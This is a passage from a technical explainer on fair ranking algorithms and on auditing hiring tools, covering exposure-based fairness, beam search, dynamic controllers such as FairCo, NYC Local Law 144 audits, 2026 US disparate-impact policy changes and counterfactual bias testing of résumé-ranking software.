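where $U_q$ is the expected utility of the ranking for training list $q$, $D_q$ is its unfairness, and $\lambda$ sets how much fairness counts. If group $A$ has the higher average merit, the unfairness is

$$D=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{Exposure}(A)}{\text{Merit}(A)}-\frac{\text{Exposure}(B)}{\text{Merit}(B)}\right)$$

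The penalty applies only when the group with more merit gets more than its proportional share of exposure. A ranking can therefore meet the criterion even when one group's scores are near zero.

The training program draws a sample of rankings, calculates the utility and exposure in each, and adjusts the scores to make the better rankings more likely. *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (2021) presents a way to do this with much less computation.

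Singh and Joachims also built a test in which reordering fails. They created 100 lists of ten documents, with about eight from a majority group and two from a minority. A document's relevance was the sum of two features, but for minority documents the second feature was always recorded as zero. As they raised $\lambda$, the trained model relied less on that feature and became fairer. They then fitted an ordinary regression and reordered its output with their earlier linear program. These rankings became less fair as the weight on fairness increased, because the program treated the regression's low estimates for minority documents as their true merit.

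The inaccurate estimates caused this failure, not reordering itself. The true value of the missing feature averaged 1.5, so a regression that used group membership could have added about 1.5 to the estimated relevance of every minority document and corrected the group's average. The trained model also had the advantage of learning from the correct relevance of every document, which an organisation would lack if its records understated a group's merit.

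### When no score is good enough

Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, set estimation errors aside. They assume that a designer knows every item's true relevance and group, and ask whether sorting by a score can then give the best balance between utility and fairness. They measure the balance as

$$T=\alpha U-(1-\alpha)V$$

Here $U$ is the sum of the items' relevance, weighted by position. $V$ is the difference between the two groups' averages of the same quantity, and $\alpha$ is the weight on utility.

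The pair of measures is "scorable" at a given $\alpha$ if, for every collection of items and every set of probabilities for drawing them into a list, ranking by some score achieves the highest average $T$ that any ranking method can, including methods that use the whole list to place each item. The designer may tailor the score to the collection and the probabilities, but each item's score must stay the same whatever else is in the list.

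Scoring each item separately is enough to rank a list if only utility matters, because each item adds to utility independently of the others. The most relevant item therefore belongs at the top, whatever the other items are. Whether moving an item up makes the list fairer to groups, however, depends on how many members of each group the list contains and where they are ranked.

The counterexample has one type of item per group, A and B, all with a relevance of 1. Every order has the same utility, so only fairness matters. A score without ties can only put all the As first or all the Bs first. With three items and the usual logarithmic position weights, the gaps between the groups are:

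| List | All As first | All Bs first | Single item in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A, two Bs | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Two As, one B | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

One list is better with the As first and the other with the Bs first, so no score can make the better choice for both. The best order for either list puts the only item from its group in the middle, and no score can produce that order.

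Singh and colleagues proved the result for longer lists and for every $\alpha$ below 1. The proof excludes weights that fall by the same amount at each position, as in a schedule with one visit a day, because both block orders are then equally unfair. But a score also does badly with these weights. With three equally relevant items, two from one group and one from the other, putting the only item from its group in the middle closes the gap completely.

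Adding randomness helps only partly. If a Plackett–Luce model gives both types the same score, it shuffles the list, leaving an average gap of 0.29. Singh and colleagues proved that, in general, no random score reaches the best balance. A random score always has some chance of putting one group entirely ahead in a list where the reverse order would be fairer, and a rule that depends on the whole list could reverse exactly those draws.

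The result for random scores depends on measuring the gap separately in each ranking that someone sees. Singh and Joachims average exposure over all the draws before comparing groups. By that standard, shuffling the As and Bs is perfectly fair and loses no utility, so the counterexample is not a reason to reject a Plackett–Luce model for a list that a website shows thousands of times.

For lists of nine items drawn equally from both types, every fixed score falls short of the best $T$ by at least $0.05\,(1-\alpha)$. In a simulation, the shortfall was about six times larger because the best ranking could mix the groups. The shortfall shrank as the groups' relevance diverged, because utility then determined the order.

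Even when fairness is measured across many lists, fixed scores can lose more utility than necessary in closing the gap between groups. In a test with five types of item and eight items per list, the highest possible utility was 13.36. The best fixed score that closed the gap reached 11.75, while a rule that took the whole list into account closed it with a utility of 13.21.

### Greedy search and beam search

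A reordering method can take the whole list into account, but it can check every order only if the list is short. Singh and colleagues tested two shortcuts. Both sort each group by relevance, as FA\*IR does, and then merge the two sorted groups.

Greedy search fills one position at a time. It tries the next item from each queue, calculates $T$ for the list so far and keeps the better choice. Beam search extends several partial lists at each step, trying the next item from either queue, and keeps the best few.

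Suppose a list has two As and three Bs, all equally relevant, and only fairness counts. Greedy search produces B, A, B, A, B, with a gap of 0.098. It puts a B in the third position because that makes the partial list fairer, although an A there would lead to a fairer final list. Beam search with four partial lists keeps both versions and finds B, A, A, B, B, with a gap of 0.040, the smallest possible.

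After sorting, greedy search evaluates at most 20 partial lists for ten items, and beam search with four lists at most 80. Singh and colleagues compared them with a trained Plackett–Luce model on four datasets:

| Data | Items per list | Source of the relevance used for reordering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 8 | True values | Beam search came close to the best possible balance. Greedy search did so when α was above 0.5. |
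| COMPAS | 10 | Model explaining 79% of the variation | Beam search did best, most clearly when α was below 0.2. All three were similar at α = 1. |
| German credit | 10 | Weak yes-or-no prediction | Greedy search did best up to α = 0.2, and beam search above that. |
| MovieLens | 20 | Models explaining 9% or 11% | Reordering matched Plackett–Luce with the weaker model and beat it with the other. |

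On the synthetic data, the Plackett–Luce model did about as well as the best fixed score, so poor training does not explain its shortfall. On COMPAS, however, reordering used a flexible tree-based model of relevance, while the Plackett–Luce model was linear. The same difference arose on MovieLens, where reordering had no clear advantage until it used the tree-based model. Some of reordering's advantage on these two datasets may therefore come from better predictions.

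The two papers with scoring and policy learning in their titles are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Reordering goes wrong if the estimates of merit are biased, and scoring falls short even if they are perfect. A sensible approach is to train a model to predict merit as accurately as possible, check its errors in each group, and then reorder the list. This also lets the organisation change $\alpha$ later without retraining. *Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness* (2023) combines the approaches differently, by training the scores for use with a step that guarantees group fairness in every ranking drawn.

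### Paying back attention over many rankings

If the same people or items appear repeatedly, a system can make up for a low position in one ranking with a higher one later. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, require each person's total attention to be proportional to their total relevance. They express both as shares that add up to 1 in each ranking, and measure unfairness after any number of rankings as

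$$\sum_i\left|A_i-R_i\right|$$

where $A_i$ is the attention that person $i$ has accumulated and $R_i$ the relevance. For each new ranking, their method chooses the order that minimises this sum, subject to a minimum ranking quality.

Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay have relevance shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in every round, and the person in first place gets all the attention:

| Round | First place | Attention so far (Dana, Eli, Fay) | Relevance so far (Dana, Eli, Fay) | Unfairness |
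|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana | 1, 0, 0 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 2 | Eli | 1, 1, 0 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Fay | 1, 1, 1 | 1.20, 1.05, 0.75 | 0.5 |

Sorting by relevance would put Dana first every time and leave an unfairness of 3.6. The quality limit can prevent a later round from making up for earlier ones. If the person in first place must have at least 80% of the highest relevance, Fay never qualifies, so Dana leads again in round 3 and unfairness ends at 1.6.

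When every individual gets a proportional share, every group does too. But the method solves an integer program for each ranking, with a yes-or-no variable for each pair of person and position. Biega and colleagues kept this manageable by considering only 100 candidates at a time.

Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, replace the integer program with a simple sort. Their controller, FairCo, ranks each item by

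$$\text{estimated relevance}+\lambda\times\text{group's accumulated shortfall}$$

In each round, the shortfall grows by the leading group's ratio of exposure to merit minus the ratio for the item's own group. It shrinks when the lagging group's ratio rises.

In one example, 51% of a news site's readers want only right-leaning articles and 49% want only left-leaning ones. Sorting by average relevance puts all the right-leaning articles on top. With one article from each side and $\lambda=0.02$, the left-leaning article falls a further 0.67 behind in each of the first two rounds. Its ranking value rises from 0.49 to 0.503 and then to 0.517, so in round 3 it ranks above the right-leaning article, whose value is 0.51.

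Morik and colleagues proved that, once the merit estimates have settled, the average gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rankings, however unfair earlier rankings were. When a group's shortfall exceeds $1/\lambda$, its bonus exceeds 1, the highest possible relevance, so the whole group moves to the top. The guarantee takes many rankings to become useful. With their setting of $\lambda=0.01$, it allows an average gap of about 1 after 100 rankings and about 0.01 after 10,000. It also assumes that exposure is scarce enough for a group at the bottom to fall behind.

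In simulations with 3,000 users, FairCo did as well as a version of the linear program that takes far more computation. On films from five studios, it reduced unfairness with a small loss of ranking quality. Equalising clicks relative to merit sometimes made exposure less fair, so the choice between equalising clicks and equalising exposure still matters. *Maximizing Marginal Fairness for Dynamic Learning to Rank* (2021) adapts fairness over repeated rankings to the top $k$ positions, where most readers stop.

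A recent controller comes from the bank JPMorganChase. Chinta, Tran and Katukuri (2026) call it FARE, like the unrelated audit method. It gives each content category a target share of first places and corrects shortfalls more strongly where the model's predictions are uncertain. They tested it on synthetic data and on logs from a short-video platform, with a target of 20% for each of five categories:

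| Method | Data | Deviation from target removed | Estimated engagement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard quota | Synthetic | 70.4% | 9.89% |
| Controller | Synthetic | 90.3% | 2.64% |
| Policy trained by evolutionary search | Synthetic | 86.2% | 2.79% |
| Controller | Video logs | 91.8% | 0.19% |
| Policy trained by evolutionary search | Video logs | 18.9% | 0.06% |

Gradual correction did much better than a hard quota, and the trained policy was less reliable than the simple formula. However, the formula failed when the researchers gave heavy weight to a second goal, variety among the top items. Its deviation from the targets then rose from 0.024 to 0.632, worse than the 0.247 without correction, while the trained policy's rose only from 0.034 to 0.088. The engagement losses are a model's estimates, because no users saw the reordered lists. If applied to people, the method would make its largest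 corrections, upwards or downwards, for the groups whose merit the model predicts least confidently.

### Early clicks and later data

When a website estimates merit from clicks, its earlier rankings affect the estimates. Morik and colleagues describe a site that starts with a random order and then ranks articles by their number of clicks. An article that happens to get the first click moves to the top, where more people see it and click on it. A fairness rule that measures merit by these clicks would give the article credit for its early luck.

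Their remedy is to divide each click by the probability that the user saw the article. Suppose 100 people visit the site, and all look at the first article but only half look at the third. If 40 people click on the first article and 20 on the third, the estimated relevance of both is 40%. In a simulation with 30 articles, the error of this estimate approached zero as more users arrived, while the error of the raw counts stayed at about 0.25. FairCo also kept unfairness low when the researchers made all the early users right-leaning.

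*Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019) trains a Plackett–Luce model with fairness constraints and a correction for biased feedback, so the correction does not require a controller.

The correction works only if the viewing probabilities are right and every item has some chance of being seen. Suppose the site assumes that 50 of 100 visitors look at the third article, but only 25 do. If the article gets 20 clicks, the site estimates its relevance at 40% when it is really 80%, and the controller underestimates how much exposure the article deserves. If nobody ever sees an article, the site can't estimate its relevance from clicks, so it has to promote some low-ranked items at random.

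### People who appear only once

A later ranking can make up a shortfall in attention only for those who are still in the system. Biega and colleagues found that authors on the question-and-answer site StackExchange appeared in relatively few rankings, so evening out their attention took longer. In a test on 3,944 Airbnb homes in Boston, where only first place counted, unfairness returned to nearly zero about once every 3,944 rankings. A host who leaves before then may never get first place. New arrivals fare somewhat better, because they start with no shortfall and rank between those who have had too little attention and those who have had too much.

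Tracking results by group and correcting them over time can compensate the group without compensating the people who were ranked too low. If a search ranks women too low in March, a controller can raise women's rankings in April, but different women may benefit. One response is that a group criterion requires only fairness to the group. Another is to use a lottery, although for people who apply only once, it is fair only in the chances they have before the draw.

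Correcting unfairness over time suits sellers, publishers and musicians who appear in thousands of rankings. A job applicant who appears in only one needs a limit on the gap between groups within that ranking, which beam search or a rule about the top positions can provide. An employer can still track outcomes across rankings to balance choices that a single ranking cannot, such as whether a man or a woman comes first when two candidates are equally good.

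## Auditing a ranking, schedule or allocation in use

A system that met its fairness criterion in testing can stop meeting it later, because applicants, cut-offs and capacity change. An audit of a system in use compares what each group actually received. It goes best in this order:

1. Obtain logs of what the system showed or gave, to whom and when.
2. Establish which group each person belongs to.
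3. Choose measures that match the stated goal.
4. Estimate how much of any gap chance could explain.
5. Trace the gap to the stage that produced it.

### Logs that fit the goal

The logs need to include people who never reached the final list, such as applicants whom a filter removed and patients whom a clinic turned away. The other records depend on the goal:

| Stated goal | Measure | Records needed |
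|---|---|---|
| Both groups appear near the top | Counts in each prefix that readers use | Every list as shown |
| Groups get equal attention | Exposure | Every list as shown, and how far users looked |
| Qualified people rank above unqualified people from the other group | xAUC | Scores and a trustworthy record of $Y$ |
| People in need have equal chances of a place | Rate of receipt among people in need | Everyone who applied, and a measure of need |
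| Groups wait equally long | Average wait, and share above a limit | Dates of request and service |

Outside auditors often cannot get these records. *Fair ranking* lists intellectual property, privacy rules and limits on data retention among the obstacles. An organisation should decide what to log before it launches a system, because auditors cannot check a list that the software has overwritten.

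### Missing and guessed group membership

Many applicants do not state their race or gender. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculate how much this could change a result. Suppose a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the employer selected $s$, and $x$ further applicants did not state their group. If all $x$ belonged to this group, then

$$\frac{s}{n+x}\;\le\;\text{the group's selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

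For example, an employer selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.90 times the men's. Another 100 applicants did not state their gender. If they were all women, the women's rate could be from 30% to 63%, depending on how many of the 100 were selected, and the ratio could be from 0.60 to 1.27.

This calculation holds the men's rate fixed, although some of the 100 may be men. It also leaves out how many of the 100 were selected, which the employer knows. If the employer selected 40, the ratio could range from 0.59, if those 40 were all men and the other 60 all women, to 1.41, if the 40 were all women and the other 60 all men.

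Gerchick and colleagues applied their formula to audits published under a New York City law on hiring software. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Where the audits gave enough information for the calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, a common warning level, if all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. The researchers consider that unlikely. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%.

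Auditors can fill in missing group data by guessing from people's names or addresses, but errors in the guesses can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose an employer selects 50% of men and 30% of women from equal numbers of applicants, and software classifies gender correctly for 80% of each. Of the people labeled as men, 20% are women, so the selection rate for that group is 46%. The rate for those labeled as women is 34%. The measured gap is therefore 12 points instead of 20.

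If the errors are unrelated to selection, an auditor who knows the error rate can correct the measured gap. With equal groups and 80% accuracy, guessing multiplies the gap by 0.6, so a measured gap of 12 points means a true gap of 12/0.6 = 20. But errors are often related to selection. Suppose an auditor guesses race from neighbourhood. Of 100 Black applicants, half live in mostly Black areas and have a selection rate of 30%. The other half live in mostly white areas, as do all 100 white applicants, and both of these groups have a rate of 50%. The true gap is 10 points, but the auditor counts half of the Black applicants as white and measures a gap of 20.

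The best way to check guesses about people's group membership is to ask a sample of them which group they belong to. The sample should include both successful and unsuccessful applicants, so that the auditor can see whether the guesses are wrong more often for one set of applicants than the other.

### Small groups and chance

Comparisons involving small groups produce many false alarms. Suppose two groups have the same chance of selection, and one is so large that its observed rate equals that chance. The table shows how often the smaller group's observed rate would still be less than 0.8 times the larger group's:

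| Applicants in the smaller group | True selection rate in both groups | Probability of a ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 17% |
| 20 | 50% | 13% |
| 100 | 50% | 2% |
| 100 | 5% | 26% |

The last row shows that a hundred applicants are not enough if the employer selects very few of them. An auditor should therefore report a range with each ratio. For selection rates $r_a$ and $r_b$ among $n_a$ and $n_b$ applicants, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

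$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r_a}{n_a r_a}+\frac{1-r_b}{n_b r_b}}$$

If an employer selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 7 of 20 from another, the ratio of the second group's selection rate to the first's is 0.70. The 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 1.31, so the data are compatible with both severe disadvantage and no disadvantage. With the same rates and ten times as many applicants in each group, the interval is 0.57 to 0.85.

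The formula treats applicants as independent, but people in the same ranking compete for the same positions, so resampling whole lists is safer for rankings. The auditor draws lists at random from the logs, allowing repeats, until the sample has as many lists as the logs, then recalculates the gap. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps gives the 95% confidence interval.

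When a group is too small to give a useful interval, the auditor can combine several years of the same employer's data or read the individual cases. Leaving the group out conceals the problem. New York's law lets auditors omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and Gerchick and colleagues found that this exclusion often removed Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and Native American applicants from the results.

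### Following a gap through the stages

A gap in final results does not reveal which part of the process caused it. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for jobs with one employer:

| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's pass rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening questions | 300 of 400 | 240 of 400 | 0.80 |
| Ranked high enough for a recruiter to read | 90 of 300 | 72 of 240 | 1.00 |
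| Recruiter offers an interview | 45 of 90 | 27 of 72 | 0.75 |
| Whole process | 45 of 400 | 27 of 400 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the stages' ratios gives the ratio for the whole process. Here, the gap comes from the screening questions and the recruiters, so an audit of the ranking software alone would find nothing to correct, and reordering the list would change the wrong stage.

Equal pass rates at one stage do not prove that the stage is fair. If the screening questions are harder on women, the women who get through may be better qualified than the men, and a fair ranking would place more of them near the top. To check this, the auditor needs a measure of merit that does not come from the screening or the ranking.

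### The four-fifths rule and New York's median test

The four-fifths rule, the best-known legal measure of group fairness in the United States, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally treated a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, whatever its purpose. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio (the women's rate divided by the men's) is 0.8, which just passes.

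The rule amounts to demographic parity with a tolerance. It was never a legal definition of discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, called it a rule of thumb.

A ratio of selection rates can also be close to 1 when rejection rates differ greatly. If an employer selects 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.92, but people in the second group are five times as likely to be rejected. When there are many applicants, even a passing ratio can mean a large difference in the number of people selected. Selection rates of 50% and 42% give a ratio of 0.84, but with 50,000 applicants in each group, the employer selects 4,000 fewer people from the second group.

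New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have had an independent bias audit within the past year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit covers sex, race and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. For tools that select people, it reports each group's selection rate. For tools that score people, it reports the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. It divides each group's rate by the highest group rate. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

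The median test can miss exactly the part of a ranking that matters. Suppose a tool scores 100 people from group A and 100 from group B:

| Part of the ranking | From A | From B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Top 50 | 28 | 22 | 0.79 |
| Top 100 (above the median) | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

The published ratio would be 1.0, but an employer who interviews ten people would interview nine from A and one from B. If the order were random, B would get one or none of the ten interviews less than 1% of the time. A prefix test would detect this imbalance. Gerchick and colleagues cite Filippi and colleagues, who proposed replacing the law's measures with ones that take more account of cut-offs and score distributions.

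The law also allows auditors to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose two employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. The first selects 40 men and 20 women, and the second selects 40 men and 60 women. The combined ratio is 1.0, and both employers can publish it, even though the first selects women at half the rate of men.

### Compliance with the New York law

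Few employers have published audits. Student researchers visited the websites of 267 employers with open jobs in New York City and spent up to 30 minutes on each. They found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, takes its title from this problem.

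Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, published up to early November 2024. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had an audit report, although an industry report found that over 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

The audits themselves often reveal little about how an employer uses a tool:

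- About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of real applicants. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, and in another every group had the same selection rate.
- Several employers' reports contained identical results for what appeared to be the same tools, so readers could not tell how much of the data came from each employer.
- The job was missing from 62% of the audits, and the date when the employer first used the tool from 86%.
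- More than half of the audits gave at least one ratio above 1. This is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, so auditors had interpreted the definition differently.

At least one ratio fell below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. None of these low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. In an earlier collection of 13 reports, Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 ratios exceeded 0.8. The two findings are compatible because those reports contained about 30 ratios on average, and a single low ratio puts an audit in the 53%. With so many small groups, some of the low ratios could also be due to chance.

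Enforcement of the law has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department responsible for it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance checks. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations. Their firm conducts audits under the law, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

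### The law in late 2026

The US government no longer supports measures of this kind. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact was unconstitutional. Under this doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group, even if the employer didn't intend it to. The Office named the Uniform Guidelines in its opinion, and the Justice Department said the EEOC's rules had pressured employers to discriminate by race.

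According to the opinion, the law forbids only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Knappenberger (2026) explains in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that employers would then need only a plausible business reason for a practice, and tests would count as job-related unless they were arbitrary. Applicants would have to show that the practice itself caused the gap and identify an alternative that serves the employer equally well and does less harm.

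Agencies then began to change their rules:

- The federal personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations on 31 July, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports.
- The Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). It will now act on a school policy that disproportionately harms one group only if the discrimination is intentional.
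- On 8 December, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) also reports the final rule. The agency's earlier timetable, as described by the National Law Review, had it taking effect in January 2027 without changing how other agencies apply the guidelines.

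Disparate impact nevertheless remains part of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, because an agency cannot repeal a statute. Courts do not have to adopt the Justice Department's reading, and applicants can still sue. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. An employer who stops measuring impact ratios may therefore be unprepared for a lawsuit.

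Group data may also become scarcer. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending employers' reports on the make-up of their workforce. On 8 December, it voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report workers' race, ethnicity and sex, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). These reports covered workers, not applicants, so they could not replace an employer's own logs. But New York's law uses their race and sex categories, and the city may now need to define its own.

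Rules outside the federal government still matter. Colorado's statute and California's regulations on automated decisions each have their own list of protected traits and disclosure duties. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

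### Using group membership to correct a ranking

An auditor needs to know people's group membership to measure a gap, but using it to close the gap may be unlawful. In the example with 200 people, an employer could replace two people from A in the top ten with two from B. The split would then be seven to three, but two people would lose an interview because of their group.

A US employer that leaves the gap may face a disparate-impact claim from applicants in B, while one that corrects it by race or sex may face a claim of intentional discrimination from applicants in A. Since 1991, Title VII has also forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Methods that adjust one group's scores or reserve positions for it are therefore much riskier in US hiring than in a news feed or a shop.

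The EEOC's guidelines on affirmative action offered some protection until the agency rescinded them, effective 6 July 2026. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court's decisions in *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), which upheld some voluntary affirmative action plans, still stand.

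A less risky approach is to use group membership to find the cause of a gap, then change the procedure for everyone. In the example with 400 men and 400 women, suppose one screening question is whether the applicant has ten years of unbroken employment, and the answer does not predict performance. Removing the question helps women most but applies to all applicants equally. The auditor should check that the new procedure selects equally capable people, since a court may ask about alternatives of that kind. This approach fails when the trait that predicts performance is unequally distributed between the groups. The employer then has to decide whether to accept the gap, train more people or take legal advice on a correction by group.

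### Testing software that ranks applicants

An auditor who lacks logs or group data can send a system matched applications that describe the same qualifications but differ in a signal such as a name. Any difference in treatment then comes from the signal. Researchers first used this method on human employers, and it has become a common way to test language models. An and colleagues (2024) found that changing only the applicant's name to suggest a different race, ethnicity or gender shifted models' hiring decisions. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found race and gender disparities in résumé screening with language models.

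Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues automated the method in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026). Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Language models wrote 100 résumés for each of five jobs, some suited to the job and some not, with no sign of the applicant's identity. The models then wrote nine versions of each résumé with different combinations of gender, age, distance from work, languages and disability. Some versions also had names suggesting North African origin.

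The ranking software was typical of current products. A language model extracted the skills and experience from each résumé, and a second model turned this summary into a list of numbers and measured how similar it was to the job description. The researchers compared each version's ranking with that of the neutral résumés:

| Measure | Range across the nine versions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1 | +0.0013 to +0.0074 | at most 0.02 in either direction |
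| Average positions moved, divided by 10 | 0.43 to 0.53 | at most 0.50 |
| Applicants who entered or left the top 10 | 1.6% to 3.2% | at most 5% |
| Share of the original top 10 who stayed there | 84% to 92% | at least 80% |
| Change in the share of suitable applicants in the top 15 | 0 to 4 points | at most 10 points |
| Ranking quality in the top 15 | 0.780 to 0.844 | at least 0.80 |

The audit applied nine measures to each of ten sets of résumés, including the neutral set, for a total of 90 checks. Of these, 86 passed and four were borderline. One borderline result was for positions moved, and three were for ranking quality. One of the ranking-quality results was for the neutral résumés, so it reflects how well the software ranks, not how it treats groups.

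These results are weak evidence that the software is fair, because the test ranked each version of a résumé only against others of the same version. Suppose the software deducted 0.10 from the score of every disabled applicant. Their order relative to each other would stay the same, so eight of the nine measures would show no effect. The ninth, the change in score, would detect this deduction but not one of 0.015. In a real pool, where disabled applicants compete with others, either deduction could keep someone from getting an interview. A better test changes one applicant at a time and leaves the rest of the pool as it was.

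The test also lacked a second neutral version of each résumé to show how much movement to expect without any identity signal. A language model reworded each résumé when it added the signals, and rewording alone might move people by four or five positions. The test cannot isolate the effect of disability or age either, because each version combined several signals.

Yashwant and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran the test once, labeled applicants as suitable by a fixed pattern instead of asking recruiters, and did not test a deployed product. Their code and data are available only on request. The method is most useful as a low-effort check to repeat whenever a developer retrains a model, alongside an audit of real applicants.

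### When measures disagree

The same test shows how much a verdict can depend on the measure. One version described an older disabled woman who lived nearby and spoke only French. Another described a young disabled man who lived further away and spoke French and English:

| | Older woman | Young man |
|---|---|---|
| Average positions moved | 5.33 (most of the nine) | 4.30 (fewest) |
| Ranking quality | 0.844 (highest) | 0.780 (lowest) |

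The older woman's version did worst on the number of positions moved and best on ranking quality. The first measure counts rises and falls alike, so a change that moves suitable people up scores as badly as one that moves them down. Ranking quality depends only on whether suitable people are near the top.

Two measures of the same event can also differ so much that only one seems serious. In the older woman's version, 16 of 500 applicants (3.2%) entered or left a top ten. The five jobs had 50 top-ten places in total, and eight of the people in them (16%) lost their places. The first figure is small mainly because most applicants were never near the cut-off.

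Combining the measures into one number hides such differences. Yashwant and colleagues count each failure as three points and each borderline result as one, then divide the sum by the highest possible total. Their test scored 1.5%, and they call any score below 15% low risk. If all nine versions had failed the four-fifths check and passed every other one, the score would have been 10%, which is still low risk.

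Disagreement between measures matters most when a buyer compares products. Suppose one tool produces the earlier ranking of 200 people, with 50 from each group above the median but nine from A and one from B in the top ten. A rival tool puts 60 from A and 40 from B above the median but five from each group in the top ten. On New York's measure, which compares the share of each group above the median, the first tool scores 1.0 and the rival 0.67. For an employer who interviews only the top ten, the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.11 with the first tool and 1.0 with the rival.

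Anyone who can choose the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that gives the preferred answer. Yashwant and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the thresholds before calculating anything. The main measure and the cut-off should also be fixed in advance. An employer who interviews ten people, for example, should set the cut-off at ten. The auditor can still publish the other measures, with their ranges, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on the choice of measure.
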